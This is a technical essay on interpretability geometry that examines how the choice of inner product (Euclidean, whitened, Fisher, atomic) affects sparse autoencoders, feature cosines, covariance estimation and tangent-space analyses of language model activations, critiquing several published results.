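If the SAE keeps the first axis, all its error lies along the second. An error of length 1 then does 1 unit of damage, while a random error of the same length does 0.505 units on average. The SAE's errors are therefore about twice as damaging as random ones, even though it has minimized its loss.

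In the 2024 LessWrong post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same Euclidean distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence.

Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim revisited the comparison later that year in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Isotropic noise looks little like the differences between real activations. Compared with a baseline that better reflects how activations vary, the SAE errors no longer did unusually large damage. Like the pruning experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, the original result shows that errors of equal Euclidean size can have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs fail in some special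 way.

### Training on the model's output

A more direct solution is to train the SAE on how its reconstruction affects the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues (2024) introduced end-to-end SAEs, which replace the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. In GPT-2 Small, these SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary ones while using fewer features per token, and their features were about as interpretable.

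For a small reconstruction error e, this loss is approximately ½eᵀGe, where G is the Fisher metric pulled back to the layer. The loss therefore doesn't require a fixed inner product, but the sparsity penalty still depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors.

An end-to-end SAE can also produce the right output through unusual activations, because the KL term doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the original activation. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a version that also penalizes squared errors in later layers, which brings back the Euclidean inner product at those layers.

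End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the rest of the model. Karvonen (2025) found in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that most of the training could use ordinary squared error. Adding the KL term for only the last 25 million tokens reduced the SAE's damage to next-token prediction by 20–50%.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo et al., 2024) introduced Gradient SAEs, which change the Top-K step so that the choice of active features also depends on gradients, a measure of output sensitivity. At the same sparsity, Gradient SAE reconstructions preserved the model's performance better than those of ordinary SAEs.

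### Whitening before training

Whitening is standard in older work on sparse coding, but SAE researchers have mostly ignored it. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested it on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 66,000 features on 500 million tokens, with and without whitening, in 12 ReLU and 8 Top-K settings. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better for all of them.

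| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting one class without the others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

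The first two rows measure reconstruction, and the others measure interpretability. The last two rows measure the effect of removing 20 features, such as those linked to gender in a classifier that should predict profession.

Sarawatula and Klindt conclude that whitening should be considered as a default when interpretability matters most. The gain in detecting concepts supports this, since it appeared in both types of SAE. The larger gains, 54% and 372%, are less convincing because they appeared only in the ReLU SAEs. Whitening changes the scale on which the ReLU penalty acts, so the same λ can give a different number of active features. Top-K SAEs fix that number, and their scores on these two measures didn't change significantly. Whitened ReLU SAEs also scored lower on both measures than Top-K SAEs without whitening.

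The model's predictions worsened more than the paper's phrase "minor drops" suggests. If a score of 1 means no damage, the gap below 1 grew from 0.020 to 0.046 for ReLU and from 0.010 to 0.032 for Top-K.

The SAE in these experiments encodes and decodes whitened activations, but it converts the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the loss. The error is therefore still Euclidean, and only the sparsity penalty uses whitened units. As a result, the experiments don't test an error measured with M = Σ⁻¹.

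This makes the drop in reconstruction harder to explain. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives equal importance to every direction, including noisy ones. But the Euclidean error still favours directions with high variance, and the penalty may too. If decoder vectors have length 1 in whitened coordinates, a contribution of length 3 along the first axis of the earlier example needs a code of 1 instead of 3. A contribution along the second axis needs the same code as before.

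Sarawatula and Klindt also ran a simulation to show why whitening might help. They mixed two sparse signals with a random matrix and tried about a million pairs of candidate feature directions. Without whitening, the directions that gave the sparsest codes were not the true ones, but after whitening they matched the true ones much better.

Part of the reason is algebraic. If the signals are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the columns of D are their directions, the covariance of the mixture is Σ = DDᵀ. The whitened directions are the columns of Σ^(−1/2)D, which are orthogonal when D is square. This argument doesn't carry over directly to the trained SAEs because they had at least seven times as many features as dimensions.

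### The atomic inner product

The same algebra leads to an inner product designed for features. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, first released in September 2025, propose that activations are sparse sums of basic units called atoms. They define the atomic inner product as one under which any two different atoms are orthogonal, and they assume that all atoms have the same length c. If D is the matrix of atoms and S the metric, this means

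DᵀSD = c²I.

When there are exactly d atoms and they span the space, D is invertible and S must be c²(DDᵀ)⁻¹.

However, at most d vectors can be orthogonal, and Hu and colleagues expect many more atoms than dimensions, so they keep S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹ but require the atoms to be only approximately orthogonal. To compare activations, they estimate S as the inverse of the uncentered covariance, the average of hhᵀ. The two formulas agree up to scale if the product of any two different atoms' codes averages zero and all codes have the same mean square. In the first version of the theory, codes are never negative, so atoms that are sometimes active together can't meet this condition exactly.

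The original argument for the new metric is that any invertible map can change the coordinates of every layer without affecting the output, but RMSNorm rules this out in the residual stream. In the extended version of November 2026, the rest of the network instead undoes the map before doing anything else. The resulting network is generally no longer a transformer with different weights, so this doesn't show that the Euclidean angles in a transformer are arbitrary.

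Hu and colleagues tested the metric on 128 names of people, places and other entities, using models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. They measured the angles between the activations at each name's last token. With the Euclidean product, the angles were centred well away from 90° across layers and models. With the atomic inner product, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia activations per layer, the centre moved to 90°. They conclude that the new metric captures the true geometry of the activations.

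### Are the right angles a finding?

The move to 90° follows almost entirely from the definition of the inner product. Let μ be the average activation and S the inverse of the average of hhᵀ over activations h. The average squared length of an activation under S is exactly d, the dimension of the activations. The average inner product of two independent activations is μᵀSμ, which is at most 1. A typical cosine is therefore at most about 1/d. In Gemma-2-2B, where d = 2,304, the average angle is within about 0.03° of 90°, whatever the activations represent.

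The test was only partly circular, because the activations used to estimate S came from Wikipedia and the tested ones came from entity names. It shows that the correction transfers from one to the other. But subtracting the average activation and keeping the dot product would also centre the angles near 90°. The most informative result is that the pairs still close under the new metric were highly related, since the metric's definition doesn't determine which pairs stay close.

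The angles between atoms have the same problem. For any n vectors that span d dimensions, let S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹ and average the squared cosines, giving more weight to longer vectors. The average is at most

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

The dictionaries in the first paper had four times as many atoms as dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula gives a typical cosine of at most 0.018, which puts typical pairs within about 1° of a right angle. Nonsense features would also fall within this limit, just as whitening makes arbitrary word categories nearly orthogonal.

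Hu and colleagues also use these cosines to judge a dictionary. They prove that an activation has at most one decomposition into K or fewer atoms if every cosine is smaller than 1/(2K − 1) in absolute value. Their stability score is roughly the share of pairs of atoms that meet this bound. The first paper reports an average stability of 99.74% for Gemma-2-2B, but the proof requires every pair to meet the bound. With 9,216 atoms, the remaining 0.26% is about 110,000 pairs.

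The score is also a weak measure of what a dictionary has learned. In the extended version, Hu and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs with about 220,000 features on Wikipedia activations. The last column below shows the score we would expect from random directions, assuming their cosines are normally distributed with the spread given by the formula.

| Model | Active features | Measured stability | Expected for random directions |
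|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 39% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 85% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 49% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 | 51% | 49% |

Most of the variation in the score comes from the number of dimensions and the number of active features. A random dictionary as large as the first paper's for Gemma-2-2B would score above 99% if nearly every activation used ten or fewer features. In that paper's comparison of training data, activations used between 8 and 10 features on average.

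This also complicates the evidence that stable features are more meaningful. In the extended version, stability correlated with how consistently a feature responded to one kind of input (a rank correlation of 0.71 over 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE). But SAEs with fewer active features score higher on stability, and their features may respond to fewer inputs. A feature that responds to only one example automatically gets a perfect consistency score.

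The extended version makes a good case for a new type of SAE with separate thresholds for positive and negative codes. This SAE had the highest explained variance and stability in all eight combinations of dataset and model. For Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia, it explained 97% of the variance, compared with 95% for the next best SAE and 89% for Top-K. These scores use Euclidean error, so they don't depend on the atomic inner product. However, there were only 300,000 activations per layer for about 220,000 features, so performance on new text matters more than usual.

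The way trained SAEs detect features gives better support for the metric. If a feature's decoder adds the vector v, the theory predicts that its encoder weights are Sv, the corresponding readout vector. Under the Euclidean inner product, the encoder weights would be v itself. Hu and colleagues report in the first paper that encoders and decoders approached the predicted relationship during training, although they started from independent random weights. This relationship arises naturally from learning to separate one feature from the others, as with the filters and patterns in brain recordings, and isn't forced by the definition of the metric.

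### Near-duplicates and clusters

Researchers often treat two features with a high cosine as near-duplicates, and a group of such features as a cluster of related concepts. The next table shows how much the cosine depends on the metric, using the variances (9 and 1) and sensitivities (0.01 and 1) from the one-feature example.

| Decoder vectors | Euclidean cosine | Inverse covariance | Output effect |
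|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | 0.92 | 0.47 | −0.60 |
| (3, 1) and (−1, 1) | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The features in the first pair look like duplicates by Euclidean cosine, but they push the output in largely opposite directions. Merging them would destroy a distinction that the model uses. The features in the second pair have nearly the same effect on the output, even though they look unrelated or even opposed by Euclidean cosine, so treating them as two independent findings would count the same effect twice.

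Some comparisons between features do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Researchers can check whether two features are active on the same tokens, because changing coordinates leaves the features' codes unchanged. They can also remove each feature and compare the changes in the model's predictions. A claim that two features are duplicates is much stronger if it passes both tests.

Euclidean cosines can still be informative. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared 32 directions, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each direction was the average difference between ten pairs of antonyms, computed without an SAE. The cosines between directions closely followed the correlations in a survey where 1,750 people rated 360 words on the same scales.

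The cosines also predicted the side effects of steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one direction to a word's activation, scaled to a third of the activation's length, and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Steering "piano" towards beautiful, for example, made the model more likely to describe it as soft. These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two scales' directions was higher. Both the side effects and the effect on the intended scale were much smaller in the 70B model.

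This is good evidence that Euclidean angles in the residual stream can reflect how concepts interact, although the study didn't test whether another metric would predict the side effects better. Choosing a metric to make features orthogonal can remove this information. If the 32 directions are linearly independent, some inner product sets all their cosines to zero, and they could then no longer be used to predict that making a piano more beautiful also makes it softer.

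## Estimating a metric and checking that it helps

The dot product requires no data. To use an inverse covariance instead, researchers have to choose which activations to measure, how to average them and what to do when there are too few. Two teams that both "whiten the activations" of the same model can therefore measure very different angles between the same two vectors.

### Choices hidden in the covariance

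The first choice in estimating a metric is which text to compute the covariance from. Suppose activations along a refusal direction have a standard deviation of 3 on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests and 0.5 on encyclopedia articles, and are uncorrelated with activations along other directions. A push of length 1 along the refusal direction then has a Mahalanobis length of 0.33 if the covariance comes from the requests and 2 if it comes from the articles, so the choice of text determines whether the push looks small or large after whitening.

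Researchers also have to decide whether to subtract the average activation μ. If they don't, they get Σ + μμᵀ instead of Σ. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 and μ = (10, 0). The uncentred matrix has 101 and 1 on its diagonal, so a difference along the first axis adds only 1/101 as much to squared length as an equal difference along the second, although the activations vary equally along both. Hu and colleagues' atomic inner product uses the uncentred matrix.

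With labelled data, there is a further choice between the within-class covariance and the covariance of all the activations. LDA finds the same direction with either, but distances change. If the two classes are equally common and their averages are D apart under the within-class covariance, the squared distance under the total covariance is

D² / (1 + D²/4).

This squared distance is always below 4, so two class averages are always less than 2 apart when measured with the total covariance. For example, averages that are 10 within-class standard deviations apart are only 1.96 apart by this measure.

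### Counting words equally or by frequency

A covariance computed from unembedding vectors usually counts each word in the vocabulary once. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, point out that real text looks nothing like this. "The" makes up about 5.9% of English text, while "isotropy" appears about once in 29 million words. Their method is ordinary whitening with each word's frequency p(y) as its weight:

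μ = Σ p(y) g_y and C = Σ p(y)(g_y − μ)(g_y − μ)ᵀ.

Yokoi and colleagues tested it on STS-B, a benchmark that compares similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. GloVe and word2vec are older embeddings with one vector per word. BERT and RoBERTa produce a new activation each time a word appears, so frequent words already count more in an ordinary covariance. To count words equally in BERT and RoBERTa, they divided each activation by its word's frequency.

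| | GloVe | word2vec | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 46.2 | 57.0 | 63.8 | 60.8 |
| Whitening, words counted equally | 52.2 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Whitening, words counted by frequency | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

Whitening with equal weights helped GloVe, did little for RoBERTa and hurt the other two, while whitening with frequency weights helped all four. Yokoi and colleagues attribute the difference to the weighted version, which they say removes more of what common words share and so leaves longer vectors for rare, informative words.

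Weighting words by frequency works best for sentence similarity, but it can stop the causal inner product from making separable concepts orthogonal, which is its purpose. In the four-word example, gender and language were orthogonal because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" counted equally. If "king" makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the cosine between gender and language becomes −0.38, even though the two concepts are as separable as before.

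Frequency weighting is closer to the Fisher metric. If the model's average prediction matches the word frequencies, C equals the average of H over contexts plus a term that H leaves out, the covariance of the mean unembedding vector ḡ across contexts.

### A few extreme activations

Some language models produce huge activation values at a few positions, such as the first token of a text. Suppose a coordinate normally has variance 1, but equals 1,000 in one activation out of every 1,000. Its overall variance is then about 1,000, almost all of it from those extreme values. After whitening, a difference between two ordinary activations along this coordinate contributes about one-thousandth as much to their squared distance as it would if the extreme values were left out of the variance estimate.

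The estimate is also unstable. A random sample of 3,200 activations would contain about three of the extreme ones, but it has a 4% chance of containing none, in which case the estimated variance is close to 1. A simple check is to recompute the metric without first tokens, or without the largest activations, and see whether the result changes.

### Why whitening fails with few samples

Let X be a matrix with n centred activations as its rows. The rows add up to zero because of the centring, but suppose that they are otherwise linearly independent, as is typical when n is no larger than d. The covariance Σ = XᵀX/n then has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse Σ⁺, which inverts the variances above zero and ignores the remaining directions. The table of dot products between whitened activations is

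XΣ⁺Xᵀ = n·X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = nP,

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Each column is a list of n numbers that add up to zero. There are n − 1 independent directions among such lists, and the columns span all of them. Projecting onto this space just subtracts the average from a list, so P = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is the list of n ones, and

XΣ⁺Xᵀ = nI − 11ᵀ.

Every whitened activation has a squared length of n − 1, and every pair has a dot product of −1. The squared distance between any two is therefore 2(n − 1) + 2 = 2n.

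This result depends only on the number of original activations. If two paraphrased prompts have activations 1 apart, and an unrelated prompt's activation is 10 away from both, all three distances become √6 ≈ 2.45. Clusters, circles and opposites among the samples disappear in the same way. This is a case of Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about similarity measures.

The same problem affects machine learning more widely. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved that if a network's first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction, gradient descent can learn from the inputs only through the dot products between examples. Whitening the training and test data together removes all information from those dot products when there are no more examples than dimensions.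 In their experiments, networks trained on data whitened this way classified photographs at chance level.

More data reduces the harm from whitening only gradually. In Wadia and colleagues' experiments, fully connected networks trained on whitened photographs still did about 20% worse than those trained on unwhitened ones with roughly ten times as many examples as dimensions.

One reason is that the largest sample variances are too high and the smallest too low, and inverting the covariance matrix amplifies these errors (Ledoit and Wolf 2004, *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*). The next table shows the effect for independent samples in many dimensions when every true variance is 1, so the correct metric is the dot product.

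| Samples per dimension | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.0004 | 3.92 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 |

With barely more samples than dimensions, whitening would weight some directions thousands of times more than others because of sampling error alone. Activations from the same text resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents contain less information than 10,000 independent samples.

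### Between whitened and Euclidean

The standard remedy is to add a constant α to every variance before inverting, which gives the metric (Σ + αI)⁻¹. A direction with variance λ gets a weight of 1/(λ + α).

| Variance | Weight, α = 0 | Weight, α = 1 | Weight, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The metric is fully whitened at α = 0 and approaches a multiple of the dot product as α grows. In between, it weights directions with variance far above α as whitening would, and gives nearly equal weights to directions with variance far below α. With α = 1, the weights of the two lower-variance directions differ by a factor of 2 instead of 100. Regularisation therefore most affects the low-variance directions, where the estimate is least reliable but whitening also differs most from the dot product.

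A compromise can work better than either extreme. Wadia and colleagues tested an optimiser that multiplies the gradient by a regularised inverse of this kind. With intermediate regularisation, it reached a lower test loss than plain gradient descent, and in fewer steps.

The effect of a given α, like that of the penalty on a probe's weights, depends on the overall scale of the activations, so it makes sense to set α as a fraction of the average variance.

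### Setting the constant

Ledoit and Wolf choose α with a formula. They replace the sample covariance S by

(1 − ρ)S + ρmI,

where m is the average variance and ρ is between 0 and 1. Apart from an overall scale, this is the same as adding α = ρm/(1 − ρ). The best ρ is the expected squared error of S divided by its expected squared distance from mI, so a less accurate S gets more shrinkage. They estimate this ratio from the data without assuming a normal distribution, but they do need the fourth powers of the activations to have finite averages. With rare extreme values, those averages can take a very large sample to settle down.

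Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, give a formula for normally distributed data that often does better with few samples:

ρ = [(1 − 2/d) tr(S²) + (tr S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)(tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d)],

or 1 if this is larger than 1.

Both formulas minimize the error in the covariance, but a whitened metric uses the inverse of the covariance. For example, for three directions with sample variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 and 100 samples, the formula from Chen and colleagues gives ρ = 0.02 and α = 0.70. This α is 70 times the smallest variance, although 100 samples are enough to estimate that variance to within about 14%. The direction with the largest variance dominates the squared error, so the formula discards nearly all the information about the direction with the smallest. A model with a few outlier coordinates would have the same problem.

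Cross-validation is a more flexible way to choose α. Researchers estimate the covariance from part of the data and choose the α whose estimate best fits the rest. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) does this by leaving out one sample at a time and can shrink towards matrices other than the identity. Bartz (2016), in *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage*, found that cross-validation performed about as well as a more elaborate method based on random matrix theory and took much less computation.

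The most relevant criterion for an interpretability tool is usually its own performance, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out examples. The final test then needs a third set of examples, because the second has already influenced α.

### Controls for a new metric

A new metric can produce cleaner pictures or better scores without capturing anything about the model. Four controls address this:

- Repeat the analysis with untrained weights, or after shuffling which vector belongs to which word. Random unembedding vectors were enough to reproduce the near-orthogonality reported for the causal inner product. Shuffling is the closer comparison, because it leaves an equal-weight covariance, and therefore the metric, exactly as it was.
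- Replace the concepts with nonsense ones built in the same way. They should have the same number of examples and share as many words with each other as the real concepts do, since shared words alone produce overlap.
- Change only the metric, as Wang and colleagues did when they replaced G with the identity. Both versions need equal tuning. If 20 settings of the new metric differ only by noise, the best of them will score about 1.9 standard deviations above their average, and will usually beat a baseline that had one attempt.
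- Measure an outcome that the metric doesn't define. Whitened activations are uncorrelated by construction, and small pushes chosen with the Fisher metric have low KL divergence by construction. Human ratings, or factual accuracy after steering, could turn out either way.

Yokoi and colleagues' comparison does well on the last two, because the two kinds of whitening differ only in their weights and the benchmark relies on human judgements.

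### Three norms on the same activations

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) compare the Euclidean, Mahalanobis and Fisher norms directly in an appendix to *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. They assume that activations lie near a curved surface, which has a flat approximation, the tangent space, at each point. Making a linear feature stronger or weaker keeps the activation on the surface, so the feature lies in the tangent space. If a feature instead traces a circle centred on the origin, the vector from the origin to any point on the circle is at right angles to the tangent there. Splitting an activation into a tangent part and a remainder, the normal part, should therefore roughly separate linear features from curved ones.

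If the columns of B are a basis for the tangent space and G is the metric, the tangent part of h is

B(BᵀGB)⁻¹BᵀGh.

The tangent space is the same for every G. The metric determines only how much of h is assigned to that space, just as the choice between orthogonal and oblique projection does.

Mackey and colleagues then read each part with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It multiplies an activation by the average Jacobian of the later layers and then by the unembedding vectors to rank tokens. Six sets of test prompts each have known target tokens, such as the unstated intermediate answer to a two-step question. For Llama 3.2 3B, the table shows the target tokens' median rank, averaged over the six sets, and the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's output. Lower is better for both.

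| Norm | Rank, tangent part | Rank, normal part | KL, tangent part | KL, normal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 19.4 | 278.5 | 4.84 | 7.45 |
| Mahalanobis | 24.2 | 86.7 | 5.98 | 5.77 |
| Fisher, averaged over contexts | 28.0 | 3,409.5 | 5.12 | 11.26 |
| Fisher, at each activation | 18.4 | 164.6 | 5.13 | 7.12 |

The whole activation had a rank of 23.9 and a KL divergence of 4.72. Whitening made the tangent part worse and the normal part much better, and the normal part then did better than the tangent part by KL divergence. Mackey and colleagues describe the Fisher results as agreeing with the Euclidean ones. They do agree on the order, with the tangent part far better in both, but the ranks for the normal part range from 165 to 3,410.

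The experiment changes only the metric, and a whitened norm doesn't determine the lens's output, so the result shows that the norm can change which part of an activation appears to contain the readable information. The Fisher comparison is less independent of the lens, because the Fisher metric and the lens both use the Jacobian and the unembedding vectors.

It is harder to conclude that the Euclidean norm is the right one, because whitening moves information from the tangent part to the normal part almost automatically. Suppose activations have mean zero and covariance [[4, 1.5], [1.5, 1]], and the tangent space is the first axis. The Euclidean norm splits the activation (3, 1) into (3, 0) and (0, 1), while the inverse covariance splits it into (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). As in LEACE, the remainder keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second. The same would happen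 with any subspace whose coordinates are correlated with the rest, even if it was not a tangent space. Repeating the comparison with random subspaces of the same dimension would show how much of the result is due to this effect.

The setup also favoured the Euclidean norm. Mackey and colleagues found the tangent spaces from each token's nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance and applied whitening only at the last step. They estimated each layer's covariance from 3,200 activations, barely more than the model's 3,072 dimensions, and added 1% of the average variance. They chose 1% because it improved the normal part the most, so the improvement in the table is a best case. A different percentage might have damaged the tangent part less.

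In a second experiment, they projected the Jacobians before averaging them, which changes the lens instead of the activation. The normal version now did better than the tangent version even under the Euclidean norm (ranks of 32.7 and 92.8), and whitening widened the gap (22.8 and 265.8). The Fisher metric computed at each activation gave the same order as the Euclidean norm (49.0 and 110.5), but the averaged version gave nearly equal ranks (135.8 and 125.0), so its agreement with the Euclidean norm didn't carry over.
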